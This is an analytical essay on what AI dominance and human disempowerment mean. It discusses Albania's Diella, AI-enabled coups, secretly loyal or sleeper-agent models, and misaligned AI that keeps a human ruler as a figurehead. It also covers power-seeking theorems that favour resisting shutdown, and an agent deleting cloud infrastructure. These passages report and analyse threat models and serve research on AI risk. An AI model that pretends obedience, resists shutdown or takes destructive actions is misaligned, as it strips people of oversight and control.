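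MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that a human minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has announced the aim of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that it wasn't there yet. The public evidence therefore suggests that human officials continued to choose who won tenders. Diella's most visible acts as minister were speeches, presumably written by humans. Even its face and voice came from an actor, Anila Bisha, who is suing for €1 million. She says she licensed them for one year, for the portal's assistant only, and that nobody told her about the cabinet post.

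Rama's case for Diella was that nobody could bribe it, but somebody could bribe the people who write, run and update the program. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of AKSHI, the state agency that developed and manages Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself in the alleged scheme. If such an agency ran a program that picked the winners of tenders, however, a corrupt bidder could bribe the agency's staff instead of procurement officials. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for decisions that Diella might make.

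In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which is to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported him as saying that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, which he acknowledged was a change from the original idea. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents under the new model, and the state will use Diella to manage a file on each business.

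These duties sound less impressive than a cabinet seat, but they could bring much more real authority. An official who receives risk scores for four hundred bidders will probably open only a few of the files, so the scores will in effect determine the outcome for the rest. Checking files by hand, if someone actually does it, counters this by raising the share of decisions that a human understands.

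### Coups with machines in place of supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power over a state, including an established democracy. These people would keep the decisions for themselves and leave everything else to machines. The report concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can do physical work through robots.

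They argue that every ruler so far has depended on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so each has a little power over him, and he has to keep enough of them on his side. If machines did these jobs and obeyed only him, he would no longer need their cooperation. He could stage a coup without recruiting supporters, withstand a general strike afterwards, and then replace the people who had helped him.

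The argument also implies that how much of a country's work AI does is a poor measure of how much power AI holds. Soldiers have power over a dictator because they can stop fighting. A machine workforce that did the same work but could never refuse would have no such power, and the dictator would hold nearly all the power.

Forethought identifies three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. The report doesn't predict that AI will have this loyalty by default, since many people will want military and government systems to follow the law, but one of its scenarios shows how it might happen. During a confrontation with a rival power, a country rushes robot soldiers into service. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law, and nobody makes clear which comes first. The robots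 will then carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

An AI system can also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the law and the public while it advances one person's interests. The head of an AI company who had already replaced most of his staff with obedient AI could order it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would build it into the one after, and eventually the models would be running military hardware. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. A general whose robots were secretly loyal to someone else would have formal authority over them and would mistakenly believe he had real authority too, and security tests might well support his belief.

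The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. A few executives or officials who kept such a workforce to themselves could have it hack into the military's existing robots or design new weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle. They might not need many robots or weapons, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped other forces from intervening.

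Nobody has staged such a coup, so the case rests on scenarios and how plausible readers find them. The claim that a leader could do without everyone is probably the hardest to accept, because he depends on people as long as they run the power stations and repair the data centres. The case avoids this problem by assuming robots good enough to replace manual workers, so its strongest conclusions depend on progress in robotics as well as in software. A weaker version needs much less, since a leader with an automated army could be very hard to remove even if he still depended on electricians.

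If the AI's loyalty is genuine, a coup of this kind brings about human disempowerment without AI dominance.

### Concentrated power without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that very few people could end up holding power without a coup, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released in March 2026. In one of her scenarios, the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, but they increasingly leave the choice to biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job. The candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. They also shape what people believe, including whether they think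 AI deserves rights.

The voters in this story keep their formal authority, since they can still choose the government. But they have lost most of their real authority, partly for the reason Aghion and Tirole gave, which is that somebody else understands the options and controls which ones come up for approval.

If AI can do all economically valuable work, most people will also lose the leverage they get from being able to withhold their labour. Hadshar points out that today nearly everyone has labour to sell, and nobody can seize it from them. Money will also buy labour far more easily. A billionaire who wants another million workers today has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to do what he wants, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, he could pay for more computing power and run more copies. Wealth would then bring power faster than it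 does now, and the wealthy would use that power to gain more wealth.

This would be very different from the present. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar accepts that she is predicting something more extreme than anything in history. She told Qureshi that if AI never improved beyond its level when they spoke, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

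Qureshi objected that people who had spent decades winning political rights would find it outrageous to lose them to mere economic forces. Hadshar replied that she doesn't expect countries like the United States to take away the vote, but thinks it could stop mattering. People might not notice, because events will move so fast that journalists and judges will need AI systems to keep up, and those systems may be biased.

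Hadshar's reply deals with the objection about rights, but the survival of the vote is a bigger problem for her story than she allows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who informs herself takes the decision back at once, because she never gave up the right to make it. Voters who understood what had happened could likewise elect someone to break up the companies. The oligarchs therefore need voters not to notice or not to mind, in every election. Hadshar says AI tools might help the majority coordinate, so it isn't obvious that the oligarchs would succeed.

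AI does much of the persuading and selecting in this scenario, but the oligarchs hold the power. If they too began to approve whatever their systems proposed, the outcome would be closer to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them.

### A leader who only believes he is in charge

In an online discussion of AI-enabled coups, Finnveden argued that a ruler who replaces his supporters with AI also loses the people who could have watched the AI for him. Someone who attempts a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power, and he can't easily use humans to control them because most humans oppose his plans. This makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. Finnveden at first concluded that if the systems handed power to the leader anyway, alignment had probably gone well. Another participant objected that misaligned AI might keep using humans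 until some later point while it accumulated more power.

Finnveden largely conceded this and added that it raised a question of definition. Suppose that after the coup the AI systems are practically guaranteed to end up in power eventually. For now they keep the human leader in place because having one is convenient for international politics, and he believes that he is in charge. Finnveden didn't decide whether this would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover.

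If holding power means holding formal office, it is a human takeover, because the leader signs the orders and foreign governments negotiate with him. This criterion is easy to apply, and courts and embassies could hardly work without it. But it lets a change in the paperwork change who counts as holding power, even while everyone goes on making the same decisions. If Albania's constitution had allowed Begaj to add Diella to the list of ministers, a chatbot with no known influence over tenders would have counted as a member of the government.

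A more revealing question is who would win if the human and the AI disagreed, but the answer depends on what they disagree about. The leader would get his way on the design of his palace, because the systems lose almost nothing by humouring him. If he ordered them to shut down permanently, they would refuse or pretend to comply. A fair test should therefore use a disagreement over something that matters a great deal to both.

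The leader's power could also change over time. Soon after the coup, an open break with him might provoke other countries to attack, and the AI systems might lose. While that risk lasted, the systems would have to give way to him on some serious matters, so he would have some real power, even if he misunderstood where it came from. Once they no longer had to fear other countries, he would lose that power, possibly without any visible event.

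Whether an AI holds power over its users depends on what it would do in a disagreement with them, not just on what it could do. In many democracies the army could overpower the elected government, but we don't conclude that the generals are in charge, because we expect them to obey even orders they dislike. By the same standard, a robot army that could depose a president but would disarm at her command doesn't rule her. What an AI would do is much harder to establish than what it could do, because a system that was only pretending to be obedient would behave well in any test it recognised as one.

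The last criterion is control of the long-run outcome. By this standard AI has already taken over, since Finnveden stipulated that it would prevail. He also remarked that the label makes no practical difference to how much a human takeover reduces the chance of an AI takeover. That may be all that matters to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. But the criterion is an odd way to decide who rules now, because a dynasty bound to fall to invaders in fifty years still governs until they arrive.

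The long-run criterion also gives strange results when a ruler dies. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Suppose a dictator's AI systems carry out his instructions for a thousand years after his death, and no living person can change them. By this criterion a human is in control, because the dictator determined the outcome, even though machines make every decision in the country. The disagreement test can't show whether he or the systems hold power, because a dead man can't object. It does show that the systems hold power over the living, who would lose any disagreement with them.

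| Case | Who holds formal office | Who would win a serious disagreement | Who controls the long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler with genuinely loyal AI | The ruler | The ruler | The ruler, if the loyalty lasts |
| Finnveden's leader | The leader | Unclear at first, later the AI systems | The AI systems |
| The dead dictator | The AI systems, if his laws appointed them | The AI systems, against anyone living | The dictator |

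The disagreement test is the best of the three for judging who holds power at a particular date, because a signature may be a formality and the eventual winner may still be weak at that date. It doesn't always produce a single winner. In the first months after Finnveden's coup, the leader could ruin the systems by exposing them to foreign governments, and the systems could ruin him by refusing to work. Each could block the other on some matters but not others, so judging whether AI held most of the power would require deciding how much each matter counted.

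## Power to act, power over people, and domination

Asking who would win a serious disagreement is a good way to find out who has power over whom, but it does not measure the power to act. A program that could design any medicine, but that nobody had to obey, might lose every disagreement and still be able to do things no government can.

### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the capacity to achieve a wide range of goals. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Amy Allen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes an early version from Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as his present means of getting some future good. The political theorist Peter Morriss treats power as a disposition, which an agent can have without ever using it. A billionaire who spends nothing still has the power to do many things, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

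Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave this definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers would all comply, but he would have no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

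Dahl measured this power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays if his professor does nothing, and a 99% chance if the professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If a polite request would leave the chance at 1%, the professor has no power over Jones by that means.

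The professor has this power before he threatens anyone, since the calculation only compares what Jones would do in each case. The power doesn't depend on intentions either. Dahl's example is a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, which gives the father a negative sort of power over him. By the same measure, a recommendation program that changed what millions of people bought would have power over them even if it had no intentions. But Dahl limited the relation to people and groups of people, so applying his measure to software assumes that software can be one of the parties.

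He also doubted that anyone could add up power of this kind. He could get ten students to attend a Friday exam almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because the number of people affected, the behaviour and the change in its probability don't combine into a single scale. Anyone who says that AI will hold most of the power over people faces the same difficulty.

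Scholars disagree about how power-to and power-over are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and the sociologist Steven Lukes count power-over as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Others, including the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, think the two are fundamentally different concepts. If Allen and Lukes are right, a system that kept gaining capacities of every sort would eventually be able to command people, though it might never use that ability.

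### Domination

Having power over people doesn't always harm them. In Allen's example, an honourable basketball coach decides how her team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and she uses her authority to improve their skills and careers. It would be odd to say that she disempowers them. The philosopher Adam Bales borrows this example in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) and reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. He stays mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it partly depends on whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without considering those interests.

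The philosopher Philip Pettit, as Bales reports, holds that a capacity to interfere is enough for domination, even if the holder never uses it. Suppose software controls a city's electricity and could cut off any household, with nobody able to stop it. By Pettit's standard, it dominates the residents even if it never cuts anyone off, because they depend on its goodwill. This leaves open whether even benevolent rule by AI would be wrong.

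Bales thinks that domination in this potential sense would follow fairly directly if AI systems became very capable and numerous and people put them in charge of crucial military and economic systems. He allows for exceptions, since AI systems that cared about humans might build institutions to restrain other AI systems. He concentrates on active domination, in which AI systems use their power over people, because it is much less clear whether that would happen.

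### The simple argument and its mistake

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. (His own guess is that AI won't seek power insatiably.) He then asks whether humans would lose power as a result. The simplest argument that they would goes like this:

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
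2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So other parties, probably including humans, will lose power.

People usually believe the first premise because money, energy and technology are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. This is a claim about power-to, but the second premise is false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer will become rich and able to do many new things, and the patients who recover will also be able to do more. The second premise is true of domination, because nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated. The argument therefore uses "power" in different senses in its two premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

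Bales writes at one point that power-over in general is two-sided in this way, but his own example of a basketball coach contradicts this. Only illegitimate power-over disempowers someone by definition.

One way to repair the argument is to add a premise about what AI systems will try to do. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so misaligned AI will attempt it. This avoids the confusion between the two senses. However, the argument now depends mostly on the added premise, and much of Bales's paper is about what would make something like it true.

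### A formal measure of power-to

We can say exactly how an agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the average value that an agent could attain over a distribution of goals. The agent lives in a simplified world with a finite number of states, and its actions move it between them. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait.

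Let V(s, γ) be the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can collect if it starts in state s and acts perfectly. The agent's power in that state is then:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over all the goals, of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and has no control over that reward. The fraction at the front converts a total into something like a reward per step. Otherwise, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

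In the simplest case, the agent chooses one of several outcomes and stays there forever. Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and call the highest reward m. The agent will choose the outcome with that reward and collect R(s) + γm + γ²m + … = R(s) + γm/(1 − γ). When we put this into the formula, everything cancels except m, so the agent's power is the expected value of m.

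If it can reach only one outcome, its expected reward is 1/2. If it can reach n outcomes, the chance that all of their rewards are below x is xⁿ, and the expected value of the highest reward is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two outcomes and 3/4 for three.

Suppose a program that can make one medicine learns to make two more. Its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A farmer who could reach two outcomes can still reach two, so her power stays at 2/3. If one of the new medicines cures an illness that was limiting her, she may be able to reach a third outcome, and then her power also rises to 3/4.

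Theft gives a different result. Suppose the program and the farmer can each reach two outcomes, and the program takes one of hers by occupying her field. The program's power-to rises from 2/3 to 3/4, a gain of 1/12, while hers falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 1/6. She loses twice as much as the program gains, so even theft doesn't simply transfer a fixed amount of power-to from one party to the other.

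An agent can also gain power by learning, even if nothing around it changes and no one else loses anything. Turner and colleagues point out that their formula assumes perfect choices, and by that standard anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win. They therefore define a second version that counts only the plans an agent knows. In their example, an agent with five possible outcomes first acts at random, then learns how to reach three of them, and finally all five. If the rewards are uniform, as before, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then to 5/6.

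The figure depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, an agent has the most power when it is off. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most goals. They compare two positions, one of which offers a copy of all the other's options plus some extra ones, under every way of shuffling a goal's rewards among the states. They prove that the position with more options gives more power than the other in at least as many shuffles as it gives less.

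They concluded from related theorems that, in many environments where somebody could switch an agent off, preventing this is optimal for most goals. Power isn't always worth pursuing, though. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or one with 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the less powerful position is the better choice two thirds of the time, because going to the other would be a detour.

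These theorems are about the power-to of perfect decision-makers in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents disempower anyone else. People who cite the theorems as evidence that AI would disempower humanity therefore need a further argument.

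### Taking what humans need

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) provides the extra premise that there are "only so many resources to go around." He argues that if we give AI systems the wrong objectives, they will compete with humans for resources and take them from us.

Bales makes a more qualified version of this argument. An AI system that invents a better mining technique may increase everyone's supply of metal. But it may also steal resources if that is easier than producing them, or use up a limited supply. Humans can also lose out from how AI systems use their power, since anyone who plants a forest or poisons a river changes the conditions in which other people live.

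A loss of this kind could lead to what Bales calls incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives. They might be unable to get food and shelter, for instance, or to form social connections. An AI system could incapacitate people without having power over them in Dahl's sense. If it covered the world's farmland with solar panels, it would incapacitate the farmers without making them do anything.

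Whether AI systems would take this much depends largely on the scope of their goals. A broadly scoped goal covers long periods and large scales. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no end date. A narrowly scoped goal for the same system would be to advise on one trade within the next minute. A system with the narrow goal needs little, but one with the broad goal could always use more. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described the extreme case, in which the system would find a use even for the atoms in our bodies. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals.

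Many systems with narrow goals might together have the same effect. Turner sketches a future in which thousands of narrow programs compete for people's attention and money as intensely as Facebook does, and nobody can get rid of them. He doesn't expect the details to come true, but he describes this as a world in which humanity has effectively lost control of the future. Bales sets such cases aside because they would need their own paper. That is reasonable, but it means his emphasis on broadly scoped goals fits a few ambitious systems better than many systems with narrow goals.

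### Ruling people

Bales's other repaired argument is that AI systems will want power over people as a means to their other goals. With it, they could use human labour and stop humans from switching them off or building rivals. This power would probably amount to domination, because by assumption the systems would be using it for their own purposes.

Even this step is open to dispute, because Bales finds two views in Allen's work. On the first, which Bales prefers, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit them. On the second, it isn't domination if they do in fact benefit, even if that wasn't the holder's aim. An AI system that hired people at good wages only to get the work done would be dominating them on the first view but perhaps not on the second.

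An AI system with power over people might leave their daily lives mostly intact. To protect itself, it might only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Broadly scoped goals would make things worse, because a system that could always advance its goals further would have a reason to extract as much work from people as it could and to suppress even minor interference.

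An AI system with broad goals would also have a reason to control the direction of civilisation, so that more of the world's resources served those goals. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's resulting loss of the influence it would otherwise have had over the broad course of civilisation. A system with narrow goals would rarely benefit from such control. It might still join other systems in seizing control if they could do so easily and agree to promote every member's goals.

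This argument works only for a certain range of abilities. AI systems that are too weak can't control humans, and those that are too strong have little reason to, because they have no use for human labour and human resistance can't threaten them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves gradually, it will presumably pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, since any system able to rule humanity might already be too capable to need to. Humans might also lose power only until the systems had improved enough to leave them alone.

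The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade. Nations often benefit from each other's labour by trading, because war is expensive and they might lose. An AI system that attacked humans would likewise risk retaliation from humans, who would use any other AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems were competing, humans might ally with some of them against the rest.

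This is less reassuring in light of the research on trade and war that Bales cites, which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but that having many trading partners can raise the risk, because each country then depends less on peace with any one partner. Trade might therefore protect humans best if there is only one advanced AI, while alliances are possible only if there are several.

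Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. Inside the Goldilocks zone, their labour is a reason to pay them as well as a reason to rule them. Above the zone, they have little to offer. They are protected there mostly because nobody has a reason to interfere with them, which is weak protection if an AI system wants the land they live on.

| Form of disempowerment | What humans lose | What must be true if AI systems rule people | What must be true if AI systems take resources |
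|---|---|---|---|
| Active domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | They want human labour or fear human interference, their abilities are in the middle range, and force works better than trade | They use the resources to gain power over people, so the same conditions apply |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build good daily lives | The same, and some systems have broadly scoped goals | Some systems have broadly scoped goals, or very many have narrow ones, and they take what people need |
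| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the broad course of civilisation | The same as for incapacitation | Some systems have broadly scoped goals and end up with the vast majority of resources |

The table simplifies Bales's account, and he says that radical disempowerment wouldn't require every one of his claims to be true. The account also assumes that AI systems will have goals, that humans won't be able to steer those goals well enough, and that the systems will be capable and numerous enough to succeed. Bales concludes that people who accept all the strong assumptions have a fairly strong case for human disempowerment, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The claims about ability have become easier to believe since he wrote, but progress in ability is not evidence that AI systems will have broadly scoped goals or that they would find force more useful than trade.

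### Humans on Earth, AI in the galaxy

People could be disenfranchised even if they are otherwise doing well. Bales imagines that humans keep control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The people on Earth might be healthy, rich and free, but they would have a say in almost nothing that civilisation did.

AI systems might leave Earth to humans because they cared about them a little. They might also do so if they didn't care at all. If humans had sufficiently destructive weapons and could still strike back after an attack, taking Earth might not be worth the risk to systems that already had everything else.

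Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment, since the humans can still run a flourishing civilisation of their own. The answer depends on the comparison. No human has power over distant stars today, so compared with the present these people have lost nothing and may have gained a great deal. They have lost power only compared with a future in which humans settled the galaxy themselves. If humans would never have left the solar system without AI, it is hard to see what they have lost.

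Nobody on Earth would need to take orders, so this case involves neither active domination nor incapacitation. It might still involve domination in Pettit's sense, which is an unchecked capacity to interfere. If the AI systems left Earth alone only out of kindness, they could change their minds, and the humans would be living at their mercy. If the humans' weapons deterred an attack, the AI systems would lack that unchecked capacity. Two histories that looked identical from Earth could therefore differ in whether AI dominated the people there.

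### Losing control when nobody gains it

Bales asks what happens to humans when AI systems gain power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what humans want to do, and argue that we can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals can't already be certain to happen, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. Success through luck doesn't count either, so a person who wins the lottery wasn't in control of winning.

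On this definition, control is not mainly about commanding other things. A farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. Chin and colleagues say staying in control has four requirements. Someone has to be able to set goals and revise them. They need a working loop in which they observe what is happening, decide what to do and act. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Finally, the parts of whatever they rely on, such as the departments of a company, have to pursue compatible goals.

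AI can interfere with any of these without taking anything over. The goal of courts, for example, is to reach accurate verdicts. AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but checking whether evidence is real is still hard. If enough litigants submit fakes, the courts will no longer have the capacity to sort them out and will lose control of their verdicts. No AI system will have gained that control, and neither will the litigants if their fakes cancel out and the verdicts become more or less random.

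A single accident can have a similar effect. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The outage limited what many customers could do without enabling the agent to do more. Chin and colleagues also cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of businesses' access to language models through programming interfaces in 2025. If those models failed, many firms could lose control at once.

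Chin and colleagues' definition also covers how people set their goals, whereas the measure from Turner and colleagues takes goals as given and captures how well an agent could achieve each of them. Suppose a persuasive chatbot convinces a man to want nothing except more conversations with it. He can reach the same outcomes as before, so his measured power is unchanged, at least in the version that assumes perfect choices. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, he may have lost some control, because AI has interfered with how he sets his goals.

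The definition is so broad that a truck skidding on a wet road and a broken thermostat both count as losses of control. The paper acknowledges that such losses are often harmless and are not new, so it insists on specifying who has lost control and over which goals. Only a loss by humanity as a whole, over its most general goals, would be close to what Bales means by disenfranchisement.

Judging control by the goals people choose for themselves creates another problem. A prisoner who wants only to read one book a week, and always manages it, counts as in control of that goal. The people on Earth in Bales's galaxy case would count as fully in control if they only ever wanted to govern Earth, but probably not if they wanted to shape the galaxy, even though their planet and neighbours would be the same. Bales's account and the measure from Turner and colleagues don't change with people's ambitions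 in this way, so they are better for detecting losses that people have learned to accept.

### When dominance and disempowerment come apart

Whether "AI dominates" and "humans are disempowered" describe the same event depends on the kind of power meant. They do if AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans, because humans are then disempowered by definition, at least for those who accept Bales's use of the word. Because "dominance" and "domination" are so similar, it is easy to assume that the two descriptions always refer to the same event.

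An AI system can gain power-to without humans losing any. If humans in the toy world can reach three outcomes throughout, while an AI system goes from one outcome to ninety-nine, the AI's power rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and the humans' power stays at 0.75. Someone measuring power-to could reasonably say that the AI had become more powerful than the humans, but the humans can still do everything they could do before. To show that they had lost something, we would need evidence about them, such as whether they still have land, income and working courts.

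The two events could also happen at very different times. Human institutions might fail under a flood of fakes and errors long before any AI system held much power. Or AI systems might build up enormous capacities for decades before they took anything from anyone, and people might be very happy during that time.

Ending AI dominance would not automatically give humans their power back. Chin and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. They also describe how the payments company Klarna cut its workforce, credited AI chatbots for the reduction, and later admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna could do this because some people still knew how to do the work. If AI systems had run the world's hospitals and power stations for a century and then stopped, there might be nobody left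 who knew how to run them.

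## How much power amounts to dominance

AI systems could hold a little of any kind of power or nearly all of it. Vinding notes that "in power" can mean anything from "mostly in power" to "absolutely in power", and he illustrates the difference with governments. An elected government is mostly in power in its country, so we could reasonably say the same of an AI system with a similar level of power. But even the government of North Korea falls well short of absolute power. For example, it can't catch every smuggler, and it has to avoid wars that it would lose.

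Ordinary speech therefore sets a low standard for being in power. People still say that democratic governments are in power even though they lose court cases and often spend less than half of the national income. A prediction that AI will be in power describes something like a change of government by this standard, but by the absolute standard it describes more power than any human ruler has come close to having.

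Some better-defined terms fall within this range. Carlsmith suggested that AIs have taken over if they end up with most of the power or resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined two stricter conditions, a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton.

| Degree of power | What the holder has | What could still restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the power or resources | More than half of whatever we are counting | Courts, voters, or an alliance of everyone else |
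| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to achieve complete world domination | Its own choice not to use the lead |
| Singleton | The final say over its whole domain, and the ability to defeat any threat to its position | Its own constitution and the limits of its technology |
| Control limited only by physics | The ability to bring about anything physically possible | The laws of nature |

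The rows run roughly from less power to more, but they measure different things. An AI that owned 5% of the world's wealth could have a decisive strategic advantage if that included a weapon nobody could counter, and a singleton could leave most of the world's wealth with private citizens.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, because whoever holds the advantage may also need to be safe from any attack. An AI system that wiped out civilisation and itself would never have ruled anyone.

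*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the dominant party can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The paper is about a country, probably the United States, that acquires very capable AI well before its rivals. Such a country would still face nuclear weapons, so it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear missiles and AI-designed defences stop 99% of them. Three would still arrive, which is enough to deter almost any government. The defences would have to stop 99.99% to bring the expected number down to 0.03.

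Experts disagree about whether AI could make this possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Others think spies would soon remove any lead. If a state gained a decisive advantage, Rendall and colleagues write, international relations could go from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. A superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of that hierarchy.

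Dominance depends more on the size of a country's lead over its rivals than on how advanced its AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over countries with present-day AI, but not over a rival that was only slightly behind. They think large leads are hard to get, partly because followers can use the leader's models. A country that feared being left behind might also resort to sabotage or even a missile strike. A six-month lead is small if AI improves steadily, but huge if AI improves as much in those six months as in the previous ten years.

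An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could seize the world but might never do so, just as an obedient army may never overthrow its government. A forecaster who uses "dominated by AI" to mean that AI will actually make most of the important decisions therefore has to show more than that some AI will have such an advantage.

### One decision-maker at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It must also have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect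 each other.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton specifies how many agencies make the final decisions, but not how harshly they rule. His examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, as could an uploaded human mind that had become superintelligent and come to dominate the world.

He uses "agency" very broadly, so a singleton doesn't need a ruler who gives orders. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, they would together count as a singleton. So would a world united by a self-enforcing moral code. Such a code might require people to give preferential treatment to others who follow it, so that once enough people had joined, everyone else would have an interest in joining too.

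A singleton can also contain many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it would only enforce a few background conditions, such as security. Its inhabitants might feel much freer than people do under many present-day governments, even though it would be far more powerful than any government today.

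We can therefore infer very little about AI dominance from the number of decision-makers at the top. A world republic run entirely by humans would be a singleton in which AI held no power. If ten thousand AI systems divided the world among themselves and none could overrule the rest, they would dominate it without forming a singleton.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But he warns that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, because there would be no better-run neighbour to invade it, take in its emigrants or inspire reform.

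Other writers use "singleton" more narrowly. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman means a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, as opposed to a multipolar outcome, in which several agents each control some resources. Bostrom's use also covers a world democracy, so readers who know only the narrower use could misunderstand him.

### Rivals and alliances

Barnett thinks one AI, or a unified group of AIs, is unlikely to take over the world violently, especially while people still widely see humans as in charge. He compares AI with the competition for wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. The shares are very unequal in each case, but one party rarely holds more than about 80% of the total. Unless AI is a special case, the most powerful system will have rivals of comparable strength that can stop it from seizing everything. Barnett therefore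 expects AI systems to trade, compromise and work within laws descended from ours. Humans might keep their legal rights and a lot of property, even if they became relatively powerless.

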